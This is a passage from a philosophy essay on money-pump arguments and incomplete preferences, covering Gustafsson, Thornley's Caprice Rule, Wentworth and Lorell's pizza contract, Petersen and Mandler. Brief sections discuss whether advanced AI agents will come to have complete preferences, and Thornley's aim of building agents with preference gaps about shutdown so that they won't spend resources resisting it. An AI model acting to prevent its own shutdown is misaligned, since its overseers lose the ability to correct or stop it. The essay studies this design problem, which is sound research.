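The proof also needs the assumption from the dual-souring tree that a gap between two options remains when either is made slightly worse. Gustafsson considers a possible exception in someone who can't compare existing with never having existed, since there may be no way to make never having existed slightly worse. He sets the case aside by restricting the theory to outcomes that someone could face in a decision.

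Gustafsson worries both about gaps and about indifference that persists despite a small charge, like the traveller's between Austin and Boston. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) are less worried. In *Small amendment arguments*, they study tests that distinguish a gap from a tie by slightly changing one option. They conclude that the results need not reveal a problem for the possibility of rational choice, and arguably do so only if the underlying relation is complete, as the traveller's is.

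### Deriving the rule of precaution

At node 3, the rule of precaution requires the owner to give up the chance of keeping the egg so as not to make a bad choice at node 4. But the owner could keep that chance and still avoid the bad choice. Gustafsson therefore has to justify the rule, and he derives it from four premises. His test case is the single-souring tree, in which the owner can keep A at node 1 or go on to choose between A− and B at node 2.

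If the owner's beliefs and preferences are not themselves irrational, Gustafsson counts passing up A and then taking A− as irrational, because the owner knew the whole tree. He calls this premise the irrationality of single sourings. It is slightly broader than the principle that a rational agent doesn't pay for what it could have kept by walking away, because it applies whichever outcome counts as walking away.

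Under a premise called rational decomposition, if an agent with rational beliefs and preferences makes an irrational series of choices, at least one choice in the series is irrational. So one of the owner's two choices must be irrational. By decision-tree separability, it can't be the choice at node 2, because only A− and B are still available there and the owner prefers neither to the other. So passing up A at node 1 was irrational.

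This covers only an owner who later takes A−. To cover the rest, Gustafsson uses future-choice independence, the premise that whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later, though it may depend on what the agent expects to choose. If the owner had taken A− at node 2 instead of the album, their beliefs and preferences at node 1 would have been the same. So if passing up the egg is irrational for an owner who ends with A−, it is also irrational for one who ends with the album.

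Gustafsson used to reject this last step. He notes that in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* he held that passing up the egg is irrational if the owner then takes A−, and permissible if they then take the album. He now thinks this implausible, because it makes whether a choice is rational depend on something that hasn't happened yet. That seems right. If the owner passes up the egg on Monday, their choice on Tuesday may show they were lucky or unlucky, but it can't change how well they reasoned on Monday.

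Rational decomposition is more contentious. Gustafsson's argument for it is that agents act at particular moments. If a series of choices broke a rule of rationality but the agent never broke one at any moment, the rule could never steer the agent away from completing the series. Rabinowicz offered a counterexample in 2012. Suppose the owner is undecided between two complete rankings:

- B ≻ A ≻ A−
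- A ≻ A− ≻ B

One ranking permits swapping the egg (A) for the album, and the other permits swapping the album for A−. But both rankings put A above A−, so the two swaps together leave the owner worse off by both. Gustafsson objects that this treats each swap in isolation. Rabinowicz suggested adding that the owner is nearly sure, but wrong, that they will keep the album. Gustafsson answers that his argument still applies, because the irrationality of the series doesn't deter the owner at any moment.

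But a rule that takes past choices into account does restrict what the owner can choose at a particular node. Under Thornley's rule, an owner who has refused A− at node 1 of the Precaution Money Pump can't take A−− at node 2, and one who has refused the album at node 3 can't take B− at node 4, so they end with the egg or the album. Gustafsson sees the appeal of blaming the last choice in this way and points out that it is consistent with rational decomposition, but it conflicts with separability. If a stranger offered the owner a choice between A− and the album, with no earlier offers, they could take either without being irrational. They face the same two options at node 2 of the single-souring tree, so under separability neither choice can be irrational there. But if rationality requires them to follow Thornley's rule, taking A− at node 2 is irrational, which violates separability.

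So the disagreement is mainly about separability. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to the money pump argument against cyclic preferences, but its objection is stronger here, because the owner can avoid the loss just by remembering the earlier offer.

Forward induction, a form of reasoning from game theory, would give the owner a reason to remember their choice at node 1. At node 2, the owner assumes that the earlier choice was rational. Passing up the egg would have been irrational if it led to A−, so they must take the album. Gustafsson replies that players use forward induction to predict what others will do next, and at node 2 the owner has nobody left to predict. He also rejects an appeal to regret. He says an owner who ends with A− will regret passing up the egg but has no reason to regret the choice at node 2, where they gave up only an album they didn't prefer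 to A−.

### An owner who knows what they will choose

Some people settle choices between unranked options consistently. Suppose the owner knows that they always go by sentimental value in such cases. In the Precaution Money Pump, they would take B− over A at node 4, so at node 3 they take the album. They would also choose the album over A−− at node 2 and over A− at node 1, so they refuse twice, accept the album and lose nothing. If they went by auction price instead, then by the same reasoning they would refuse all four offers and keep the egg. In either case, they have no reason to pay a dollar to protect themselves from a choice they know they won't make.

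Gustafsson answers that his derivation assumes nothing about the owner's beliefs, so its premises are no less plausible when the owner is certain. He suspects the objection gets its appeal from a different claim, that an agent certain of following a tie-breaking rule would be irrational to depart from it. That claim would block his argument, but it contradicts separability.

This answer is unsatisfying because the derivation ought to take beliefs into account. Suppose the owner has followed their rule without exception for forty years, passes up the egg expecting to keep the album, and then takes A− on a whim. They end up a dollar short because they mispredicted their own choice. Gustafsson excludes losses that come from ignorance of the offers, but the irrationality of single sourings still applies to an agent that knows the tree and mispredicts its own choices. If we limit the premise to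 agents that foresee taking A−, the derivation no longer applies to an owner who expects to take the album, since future-choice independence lets expectations matter.

Gustafsson could reply that the owner knows what they are doing when they take A−, whatever they expected earlier. But then the fault would most naturally lie in the choice at node 2, and separability rules out finding fault there. The rule of precaution is much more plausible for an owner who has no idea what they will do at the next node, or who decides by tossing coins.

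### Keeping to a plan

The owner could also decide at the start to keep the egg and then stick to that decision. Philosophers call this resolute choice. A resolute agent carries out its plan even when it would have chosen differently without one. Edward McClennen gave the best-known defence of the idea in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. Gustafsson also credits him with the separability principle, although McClennen stated it in order to reject it.

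*Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six versions of resolute choice, which differ in what keeps the agent to its plan:

| Version | What keeps the agent to its plan | Gustafsson's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It follows the plan even if it prefers not to | Acting against one's overall preference is irrational |
| Revision | Adopting the plan changes its preferences | If it must change its preferences to escape, the old ones were at fault |
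| Constraint | Adopting the plan makes it unable to deviate | People with plans can still break them |
| Second-order | It has a higher-level preference for steadfastness | Its ordinary preferences should already include everything it cares about |
| Fine-grained | It prefers outcomes reached by keeping to the plan | Having once made a plan is not in itself a reason to keep to it |
| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers not to | Deviating isn't irrational when the agent has no preference against it |

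Gustafsson also objects that the revision and constraint versions change the tree. If adopting a plan alters what the agent wants or can do, then adopting it is an extra option at node 1. We can suppose this option has a cost, and if the cost is high enough, the agent rejects the option and faces the original pump.

Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way when comparing them. On his view, the owner has a gap only if they would compare the egg and the album and still rank neither at least as high as the other. He therefore rejects the idea that a gap is only a comparison the owner hasn't made yet, which someone might use to defend revision by arguing that forming a preference at node 4 changes nothing.

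The candidate with cyclic preferences shows why resolute choice can be hard to defend. To keep the full professorship in the Upfront Money Pump, they have to turn down the assistant professorship at node 3, although they prefer it. The plan was attractive because it protected them from paying the dean, but by node 3 they have already refused to pay and he can no longer get their money. Keeping to the plan now only gets them a contract they like less. McClennen's defenders can say that the plan as a whole still serves the candidate better than paying at node 1 would have. Gustafsson replies that the alternative at node 3 is the assistant professorship, since paying at node 1 is no longer an option.

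The owner of the egg, by contrast, can plan to refuse all four offers in the Precaution Money Pump without ever acting against a preference. At node 1 they prefer A, the result of the plan, to A−, and at node 2 they prefer it to A−−. At nodes 3 and 4 they have no preference between the egg and what the trader offers. The conservative version is therefore enough. Gustafsson accepts that his objection to acting against one's preferences doesn't apply to this version, and that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required agents to be resolute in this way. The Upfront Money Pump would still work.

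He therefore has to deny that rationality requires it. At node 4, the owner who planned to keep the egg can still take B−. They didn't prefer their plan to the one that ends with B−, and they presumably excluded that one only because they could have had the album without paying the extra dollar. They can no longer get the album at the old price, so this reason no longer applies. Taking B− would make their earlier refusal of the album look foolish, but Gustafsson doesn't think it would be irrational in itself.

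### Whether the rejected option is a sunk cost

Gustafsson describes the option the owner passed up as a sunk cost, a loss that nothing they do now can recover. People commit the sunk-cost fallacy when they let such losses guide them, as when someone sits through a dreadful play because the ticket was expensive. At node 2 of the single-souring tree, the egg without a charge is gone, and Gustafsson thinks caring about it is the same kind of mistake. The economist Mark Machina had tried to answer this objection in 1989. According to Gustafsson, Machina showed that earlier choices can affect the value of present options, as when someone who has already eaten is no longer hungry, but not that an option the agent passed up can affect it.

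The comparison with the theatre is weaker than it looks, because the person in the theatre would rather leave and gives up a pleasant evening over money they can't get back, while the owner who chooses the album over A− gives up nothing they prefer to the album. The owner uses their memory of the egg to decide between two options that their preferences leave open, as they might use a coin toss. Gustafsson's argument may show that the lost egg is no reason to value the album more, but the owner can choose the album without valuing it more.

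Gustafsson's own position allows this. He says that the conservative version of resolute choice violates separability only if rationality requires agents to follow it. So an owner who follows it out of settled habit isn't irrational for doing so at nodes 2, 3 and 4. Gustafsson can criticise only their refusal at node 1, which begins a plan that leaves them with the egg and all their money. An owner who follows his advice pays a dollar, and Gustafsson then concludes from the payment that their preferences are irrational.

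Johanna Thoma raised a related objection in 2020. She argues that a money-pump argument fails if it relies both on backward induction and on the principle that an agent should follow a plan exactly when it would choose that plan's result from the results of all the available plans. She links each of these to a different standard of success, and argues that the two standards can conflict. One requires an agent to do well by its preferences among the options open to it at each moment, and the other among the options it had at the start. Her example is an agent that violates independence and can't meet both standards at the same node. Gustafsson replies that agents that maximise expected utility never face this conflict, and that an agent forced to fail one of the standards is irrational. This is a reasonable reply about her example, but it doesn't count against the owner of the egg. The owner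 can meet both standards without closing the gap in their preferences, because if they refuse all four offers, they never choose something worse than an option still open, and they end with something no worse than anything they could have had at the start.

### What rationality requires and what an agent will do

In reply, Thornley focuses less on whether separability is true than on what money pumps are used to show. He points out that Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires of agents, while people who worry about the safety of artificial intelligence have used money pumps to predict how agents will turn out. They expect sufficiently advanced artificial agents to have complete preferences, because such agents won't behave in ways that lose them things they value. The Precaution Money Pump supports this prediction only if we assume that these agents won't let rejected options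 affect their later choices. Thornley thinks they have good reason to let rejected options affect those choices, because this protects them from losses and never requires them to act against a preference.

He is right for that purpose. An artificial agent designed to record the offers it has refused and follow the Caprice Rule will refuse at node 1 and finish with the egg or the album. The trader can tell it that a rational agent would have paid, but he won't get the dollar. This also answers the question AK and the other LessWrong users were discussing, whether an agent without a utility function will lose money. The Precaution Money Pump takes money from an agent that has a gap in its preferences, ignores the options it has turned down, and guards against its own later choices. Such an agent would keep its dollar if it remembered those options, but it can still lose it if it only stops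 guarding against its later choices.

The pump could work on a real agent. A simple program with a gap like the owner's would pay at node 1 if it planned afresh at every node, kept no record of past offers and avoided any branch that could end badly. If it didn't avoid such branches, it could do worse, since it might pick A−− at node 2 and lose two dollars. Its designers could prevent both losses by giving it complete preferences, but a memory or a fixed way of settling gaps would also work.

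Gustafsson replies that he is asking whether a rational agent may have preferential gaps, not predicting how anyone will behave. In his view, an agent that protects itself by acting irrationally hasn't shown that its preferences are rational. But to apply this reply to the owner, he has to show that refusing the first offer is irrational even when the owner knows they will keep to their plan. That requires both separability and the claim that single sourings are irrational, and an owner who has kept the egg and the dollar has little reason to accept those two principles together.

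## Unknown future offers and the pressure to complete preferences

In the Precaution Money Pump, the owner of the egg can plan to keep both the egg and the dollar because they know all four offers before the first arrives. But people often have to accept or refuse an offer without knowing what will follow it. Wentworth used to think that an agent with gaps but no cycles had nothing to gain from a utility function. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, persuaded him otherwise. Wentworth and David Lorell then argued that an agent with gaps can do better by its own standards by committing in advance to certain trades. These commitments fill in its missing preferences, so an agent that keeps making them ends up with a utility function.

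### A contract about pizza

Wentworth and Lorell imagine that the two of them have to share a pizza, and they score the toppings as follows:

| Topping | John Wentworth | David Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Sometimes someone offers to swap John and David's pizza for a different one, and either of them can veto the swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If we treat the pair as one agent, it has a preferential gap between mushroom and anchovy and another between anchovy and pepperoni. When they have a mushroom pizza and can get pepperoni only by first trading for anchovy, they face the single-sweetening tree, and they keep the mushroom pizza because John vetoes the first swap.

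They can avoid this by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair then has complete preferences: sausage ≻ pepperoni ≻ anchovy ≻ mushroom ≻ cheese.

Whether both of them should sign depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and someone always offers anchovy for mushroom and then pepperoni for anchovy. Under the contract they always end with pepperoni. This is much better for John, but David gains nothing, because an even chance of mushroom or anchovy was already worth 2 to him on average. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to let chance decide which promises take effect. In this example, John gives up his veto for certain, and a coin toss at signing decides whether David gives up his.

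| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.5 | 2 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3 | 2 |
| David's promise depends on a coin | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2 | 2.5 |

The coin keeps the chance of anchovy at 50% and turns all the mushroom into pepperoni, so both of them gain.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that this works in general. Suppose an agent prefers Y to X but has no preference between Z and either of them. It can commit to swapping X for Z with one probability and Z for Y with another, and choose the two probabilities so that it ends up with Z as often as before. The only effect is to move some probability from X to Y. The agent therefore has a reason to make such commitments as long as it has three options like these. By the test of adding a dollar, it has them wherever it has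 a gap. Once it has no gaps left, its options fall into groups of ties that we can number in order of preference, and the numbers are a utility function.

Wentworth and Lorell offer this as a sketch and list several weaknesses. John and David need similar beliefs about which offers will come, or they may not find terms that suit both. They also have to reach an agreement. A commenter suggested that if they were castaways waiting for a boat with room for one, neither would sign a contract that left him behind. The oddest feature is that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they looked ahead while trading, they would see that anchovy leads to pepperoni, and neither would need a contract to accept anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell reply that some real agents are like this, because a designer, evolution or a training process may shape an agent's preferences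 to suit future offers, and the agent may then act on them without looking ahead.

### Offers that may or may not come

Thornley replied that the contract solves a problem that comes from the veto. Under his Caprice Rule, which excludes any plan whose result is worse than another available result, an agent that knows about both swaps never ends with mushroom, so it gains nothing from a contract. Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead and still not know which offers it will get. When someone offers John and David anchovy in exchange for mushroom, they may not know whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni.

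Thornley then extended the rule to uncertain offers. Suppose the owner can swap the egg (A) for the album (B), and there is a 0.5 probability that the trader will then offer the egg plus a dollar (A+) for the album. Let p be the probability that the owner would accept this second offer. Swapping the egg for the album then amounts to choosing the lottery

0.5p(A+) + (1 − 0.5p)(B).

The owner compares this lottery with the egg. If they prefer one, they choose it, and otherwise they may choose either. Suppose they would certainly accept the second offer, so p is 1. Using the same scores as before, the lottery averages 7.5 for both auction price and family value, while the egg scores 10 for auction price and 4 for family value. The owner has a gap between the lottery and the egg, so they can keep the egg without following a dominated plan.

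A commenter objected that the owner should still swap, because swapping might leave them better off and can't leave them worse off. If the second offer comes, they get A+, which is better than A. If it doesn't, they have the album, which is no worse than A by their standards. The argument is appealing, and it would put pressure on agents with gaps in their preferences, because any chance of a better offer later would settle a choice that those preferences leave open.

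Thornley answered that the principle behind the objection leads to a cycle. It requires an agent to prefer one option to another if its outcome is better in some event and isn't worse in any. Suppose someone tosses a coin, and the owner compares the egg and the album with two tickets:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Album | B | B |
| First ticket | B− | A+ |
| Egg | A | A |
| Second ticket | A− | B+ |

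The album beats the first ticket, because B is better than B− on heads and there is a gap on tails. The first ticket beats the egg because of the extra dollar on tails. The egg beats the second ticket because A is better than A− on heads, and the second ticket beats the album because B+ is better than B on tails. An owner who follows the principle therefore has a cycle of four strict preferences, which a trader can exploit with the Upfront Money Pump. The commenter suspected that Thornley had changed the events from one comparison to the next, but the same coin toss works for all four.

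This is good evidence for AK's conjecture. The commenter's principle would have made preference gaps a disadvantage when offers are uncertain, but an agent that adopts it while keeping its gaps acquires cyclic preferences, which are more dangerous than the gaps. The dominance principle in Gustafsson's three-gamble method avoids this problem because it yields no preference when there is a gap between the outcomes in some event.

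The owner may also have no idea that the trader could come back with A+. Thornley compares missing such an offer to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won. He adds that the owner won't change their preferences because of it, since they don't know what they missed. Another commenter pointed out that the same argument could be used to defend cyclic preferences, since an agent that has them and never looks ahead will keep paying for trades it likes and has no reason to change either. In both cases, the pressure to change has to come from something that keeps track of the losses, such as a designer or a training process.

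### Two trees that pull in opposite directions

Thornley also considered a designer who looks ahead and an agent that doesn't. Suppose the agent is equally likely to face either of two trees. In one, it can take the egg at once, or take the album and then be able to swap it for A+. In the other, it can take the album at once, or take the egg and then be able to swap it for the album plus a dollar (B+). At the first node, the agent sees only a choice between the egg and the album. It takes the egg with probability p and otherwise takes the album.

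The agent's plan is dominated if it takes the egg in the first tree or the album in the second. If the trees are equally likely and the agent takes the egg with probability p, the probability of a dominated plan is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. Committing the agent to always taking the egg, or always taking the album, therefore doesn't make a dominated plan less likely. If the first tree has a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4, committing the agent to the album reduces the probability of a dominated plan to 0.4, which is the lowest the designer can get without building an agent that looks ahead. An agent that looks ahead can follow the Caprice Rule.

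Thornley's arithmetic is right, but it covers only commitments about the first choice. Suppose that the agent tosses a coin whenever it has a gap and that the two trees are again equally likely. The designer could leave the first choice to the coin and commit the agent to accepting whatever comes with an extra dollar at the second:

| Agent | A | A+ | B | B+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin at both nodes | 37.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
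| Tosses a coin at the first node, then takes the extra dollar | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The agent still ends with an egg half the time and an album half the time, but it gets the extra dollar twice as often. This is the kind of improvement Wentworth and Lorell described. The agent now takes A+ over B and B+ over A every time, as it would if it were indifferent between the egg and the album. So even in Thornley's example, the designer of an agent that can't look ahead can gain by filling its preferential gaps.

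A designer can also improve the results of an agent with complete preferences by committing it to certain trades, so the pizza argument doesn't show that gaps in preferences are the problem. Suppose an agent prefers A to A−, but it often meets traders who give A+ to anyone who has A−. If the agent can't look ahead, it will refuse to trade A for A−, and its designer may get better results by making it accept. Thornley concludes that the pizza argument is more about the value of commitments than about incomplete preferences. That seems right for agents that can't look ahead, since they do worse for it whether or not their preferences are complete.

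Wentworth wasn't persuaded, because he thought small decision trees with known offers were a poor model of the real world. He pointed out that in all of Thornley's counterexamples, the agent is indifferent between keeping its gaps and filling them. He suspected that this happens because a small tree implicitly gives most possible trades a probability of zero, and a commitment about a trade that never comes up makes no difference. In a world with many more opportunities to trade, he expected such cases to matter much less.

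### What a rule with a memory guarantees

Sami Petersen, who wrote *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replies that his results assume nothing about the size of the tree. They concern Dynamic Strong Maximality, his name for the rule that adds a memory to Bradley's Strong Maximality.

Petersen sets two standards for such a rule. An agent is unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The second standard is stricter, so any opportunistic agent is also unexploitable.

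In trees without chance events, his rule meets the harder standard because an agent that replans at every node never has to change its mind. If a plan is acceptable at the start, the rest of it is still acceptable at every later node on its path. If a continuation is acceptable later, the plan containing it was acceptable at the start. The agent can therefore reach exactly the outcomes that Strong Maximality would permit in a choice from a full list.

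In trees with chance events, a plan specifies what the agent will do after each way an event could turn out. The agent assigns the events precise probabilities and calculates each plan's expected value under each utility function in its set. It ranks one plan at least as high as another only if the first plan's expected value is at least as high under every function. Assuming that the agent's preferences don't change as it moves through the tree, Petersen proves the same match between earlier and later judgements. For an agent that replans at every node, the proof doesn't cover cases in which someone has predicted the agent's later choice and arranged an event based on that prediction.

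The commenter who wanted the owner to swap was asking for more than these results guarantee. If A+ has only a 0.5 probability of being offered, Petersen's rule still lets the owner keep the egg. The rule does guarantee that the agent couldn't have done better given what it knew and valued. An agent that is wrong about the decision tree may make a mistake, but an agent with complete preferences can make the same one. For example, an owner who is indifferent between the egg and the album and doesn't know about A+ might also keep the egg and miss the extra dollar.

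Surprise offers create a problem for agents that violate transitivity as well as completeness. Suppose the dean's candidate has the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ∥ A and must choose between the full professorship (A) and the assistant one (C). They take C, expecting no further offers, and the dean then unexpectedly offers to swap it for the associate professorship (B). If they accept, they end up with B when they could have had A, and if they decline, they keep C when they could have had B. With transitive preferences, they would have preferred A to C and taken it at the start. Petersen therefore adds transitivity for agents that may meet unexpected options, although his results for known trees need only strong acyclicity. So in this case, not knowing the offers gives an agent a reason to have transitive preferences, but not complete ones.

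In *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*, Petersen looks for the most permissive choice rule that an agent with incomplete but transitive preferences can follow. According to the paper's abstract on PhilPeople, Aumann's doubts about completeness may conflict with the common view that a rational agent's choices over time must be consistent, even in mundane decisions.

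### Whether past choices fill the gaps

An agent that remembers what it has turned down might still gradually lose the gaps in its preferences. Wentworth asked Thornley whether the Caprice Rule adds a preference each time the agent decides between two unranked options, until its preferences are complete. The answer matters to them because Thornley hopes to build artificial agents that don't rank being shut down against continuing to run, so that they won't spend resources to prevent a shutdown. Thornley granted that such an agent's preferences might become complete once it had chosen from a wide enough range of options, but he thought this might take a very long time or never happen.

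The Caprice Rule restricts the agent less than this suggests, because choosing the album over the egg once doesn't commit the agent to choosing it again. Suppose the owner swaps the egg for the album, swaps back, and then refuses to trade the egg for the album plus a dollar. If they had complete preferences and followed them at each swap, they would make the first two swaps only if they were indifferent between the egg and the album, and they would then accept the third offer for the extra dollar. The Caprice Rule lets them refuse it because they end with the egg, which isn't worse than anything else they could have had.

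Petersen calls the worry about gradual completion "trammelling". He and Eric Chen answer it for cases where the decision tree is known, using Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the ones they require and the one it actually makes. They imagine a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone either way. Similarly, an agent partway through a plan may look as if it strictly prefers the result, but its preferences originally permitted other plans. The rule excludes only plans that were already unacceptable at the start.

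Wentworth thought that this changed the meaning of the question. If the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences, he wrote, the gaps in its preferences have closed all at once instead of gradually. Petersen replied that no complete ranking predicts what the agent would do in other situations. An agent choosing from A, A+ and B will take A+ or B, and we could explain this by saying that it is indifferent between A+ and B. But if it then has to choose from A+, B and B+, that explanation predicts that it will always take B+, whereas an agent with a gap may still take A+.

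Both have a point. Within a single tree, the agent may take the same path as an agent with complete preferences, but across different trees it can still make choices that no single ranking would allow. Thornley's hope for shutdown may depend on which of these matters more. Whether the agent can be exploited does not, because it avoids dominated plans either way.

A past choice can determine a later one when the agent faces an outcome it hadn't considered. Suppose the owner swaps the egg for the album, expecting no further offers, and the trader then offers the egg less a dollar (A−) for the album. Under Petersen's rule for such cases, the owner must keep the album, because A− is worse than the egg they gave up. If this had been their only decision, they could have chosen either. Petersen accepts that this is a form of trammelling and proves limits on it for decision trees without chance events.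 If the agent discovers new choices but no new outcomes, it can still choose any previously acceptable outcome that remains available.

For new outcomes, he divides the options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. Suppose no amount of money could make the owner prefer an egg to an album, or an album to an egg. Eggs with various sums of money then form one class, and albums with various sums form another. The owner can always choose between the best option in one class and the best in the other, whatever they chose before. With more classes, at least one option in each also stays open.

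This limit doesn't apply to many ordinary gaps. Most people who can't rank the egg and the album would take the egg if it came with a million dollars. They can compare the plain egg with the egg plus a million, and the egg plus a million with the album, but they can't compare the plain egg with the album. So their options don't divide into the separate classes that Petersen's proof requires. Another of his results doesn't need these classes, but it covers only options to which the agent prefers nothing, available or not. An owner who would always like another dollar has no such option. Petersen therefore shows that some gaps remain after any number of surprises, but he doesn't show this for gaps like the owner's.

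### An agent that does not mind having its gaps filled

An agent usually has a reason to protect its preferences. If the owner preferred the egg to the album, they would refuse a treatment that reversed this preference, because it would lead them to choose the album, which they now consider worse. Thornley admits that this reason disappears when the owner has a preferential gap between the two. If a treatment made them prefer the egg, they would later choose the egg, but they don't now prefer the album to it. He calls this a serious limitation of his proposal, since an agent would have no such reason to keep the gaps he wants it to have.

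Tim Williamson has argued that agents with gaps in their preferences will often prefer to keep them, because filling one gap may change how they choose between other options in ways that look bad to them now. Thornley wasn't convinced by a short version of the argument. The argument doesn't seem to apply to an agent that fills its gaps by adopting one of the ordering extensions in Suzumura's theorem. Such an extension keeps every strict preference the agent already has, so the agent will never choose an option that it now disprefers to another available option. But an agent that filled its gaps carelessly could have this problem.

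Being indifferent to having a gap in its preferences filled doesn't make an agent willing to pay for it. Suppose that, before the owner chooses between the egg and the album at no charge, a trader offers to make them prefer the egg in exchange for a cent. If they accept, they end up with the egg less a cent, when they could have had the egg for free. The Caprice Rule therefore tells them to refuse. One commenter tried to build a money pump by charging an agent to complete its preferences, but withdrew it after realising that an agent following the Caprice Rule wouldn't make the mistake that completing them was meant to prevent.

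If the trader instead pays the owner a cent to undergo the treatment, the owner may accept and end up with the egg plus a cent. The owner may also refuse and take the album, which isn't worse than the egg plus a cent. The only dominated plan is to refuse and then take the plain egg. So a small payment can lead an agent to give up a gap in its preferences, but those preferences don't require it to accept.

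Some agents may dislike the gaps in their preferences for their own sake. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* models people for whom a single missing preference among their options can make the whole set of options less valuable. Such a person might well pay a cent to be able to rank the egg and the album. They would be paying for relief from indecision, so the payment wouldn't show that their gaps had made them exploitable.

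## When preferences are read off choices

So far, an agent's preferences have meant its own ranking of the options, which may leave some unranked. AK's correspondent in the original LessWrong thread was thinking about behaviour instead, since an agent still does something when it faces a choice between options it hasn't ranked. The correspondent argued that Dr Malicious has a reason to push the agent into such choices unless its behaviour implies an ordering, and that he would have no reason to bother with an agent that orders everything. He might even develop nanobots that destroy peach ice cream, one of the things AK couldn't weigh against Shakespeare.

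Economists have a similar answer for people who claim to have no preference. According to Mandler's *Economics without Preferences* (2025), they "make agents choose and declare that their choices reveal their preferences".

The correspondent is right about some agents. The commenter who asked for a Dutch book against an incomplete agent described one that tosses a coin the first time it chooses between two options and then sticks to the result. Suppose the owner of the egg does this separately for each pair. The tosses may lead them to choose the album (B) over the egg (A), and the egg less a dollar (A−) over the album. They also choose A over A−, so their choices form a cycle. If they follow the tosses at each offer without looking ahead, they swap the egg for the album, then the album for A−, and end up a dollar poorer. They would be safe if they used a single toss to pick a complete ranking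 consistent with their existing preferences, but then they would be acting on an ordering, as the correspondent recommends.

Another LessWrong user put the claim as a dilemma. Either someone can make a Dutch book against an agent with incomplete preferences, or the agent acts as if it followed one of the utility functions that fit those preferences. But there is a third possibility, which the economist Michael Mandler has defended for more than twenty years.

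### One owner under two descriptions

Mandler argues in *A difficult choice in preference theory* (2001) that rationality implies completeness or transitivity but not both. He returned to this thesis in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005). The argument depends on two meanings of "preference": what an agent chooses, and what it judges to be better for itself. In his book chapter *The Rationality of Choice* (2025), Mandler claims that under either meaning an agent can violate one of the two axioms without making itself worse off.

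Suppose the owner of the egg and the album gives up what they have only for something they strictly prefer. A trader makes four separate offers, two when the owner has the egg and two when they have the album:

| Owner has | Trader offers | Owner ends with | Owner's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg (A) | Album plus a dollar (B+) | A | No preference |
| Album (B) | Album plus a dollar (B+) | B+ | B+ ≻ B |
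| Album (B) | Egg plus a dollar (A+) | B | No preference |
| Egg (A) | Egg plus a dollar (A+) | A+ | A+ ≻ A |

If preference means choice, completeness holds trivially, because the owner always ends with one of the two options. But transitivity fails, because the owner has chosen A over B+, B+ over B, B over A+, and A+ over A, which forms a cycle. Calling some of these choices ties doesn't restore it. An observer who also saw the owner keep B+ when offered A might decide that A and B+ are tied. By the same reasoning, A and B are tied. Transitivity would then require B+ and B to be tied too, but the owner always takes the extra dollar.

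If preference means the owner's own ranking, the last column gives the full ranking, which puts A+ above A and B+ above B but doesn't compare any egg with any album. This ranking is transitive but incomplete. The same person's preferences therefore violate transitivity when they are read off the four choices, and completeness when they are taken to be the owner's ranking.

No utility function over the four options fits these choices. It would have to rate A at least as high as B+, B+ higher than B, B at least as high as A+, and A+ higher than A, so A would be rated higher than itself. The owner therefore doesn't act like any agent with a utility function, and according to the dilemma Dr Malicious should be able to exploit them.

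A trader can't exploit this cycle. He would have to move the owner from A to A+, from A+ to B, from B to B+ and from B+ back to A, charging a little along the way, but the owner refuses to go from A+ to B. The owner chose B over A+ only when they already had B. The cycle combines choices made from different starting points, and no series of offers takes the owner through all of them.

The rule protects the owner in the same way that vetoes protect Wentworth's committee, and it has the same drawback, because the owner misses improvements that take two steps. It also protects the owner only against offers. Dr Malicious could still steal the egg, but he could steal from agents with utility functions as well.

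Mandler argues that maintaining the status quo in this way explains several habits that behavioural economists have treated as mistakes. One is the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. Suppose the owner wouldn't sell the egg for less than $60 but, if they didn't have it, wouldn't pay more than $40. Dr Malicious would lose at least $20 each time he bought the egg and sold it back. He needs someone with the opposite habit, like the agent in Hara, Ok and Riella's example, which sold a gamble for $40 and could be led to pay $50 to get it back.

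Behavioural economists usually explain the endowment effect by supposing instead that people's preferences change with what they own. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person with different possessions as several agents, so nobody can judge whether a decision makes that person better or worse off. His own explanation keeps a fixed ranking by which to measure a loss, which is a reason to prefer it when the question is about exploitation. But that doesn't show his explanation is true, since the owner in the table might simply grow fond of whatever they own.

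Other researchers have also stopped using a single ranking to describe both judgement and choice. Nishimura and Ok (2018) use two relations. One covers the easy comparisons and may be incomplete, and the other covers everything the agent chooses and may be intransitive where the choices are hard. *Choices without preferences*, a psychology paper, divides the theory of rational choice into a theory of preference and a theory of how people implement their preferences when these don't settle a choice. An agent with incomplete preferences can keep what it has, or choose arbitrarily and then stay consistent with that choice.

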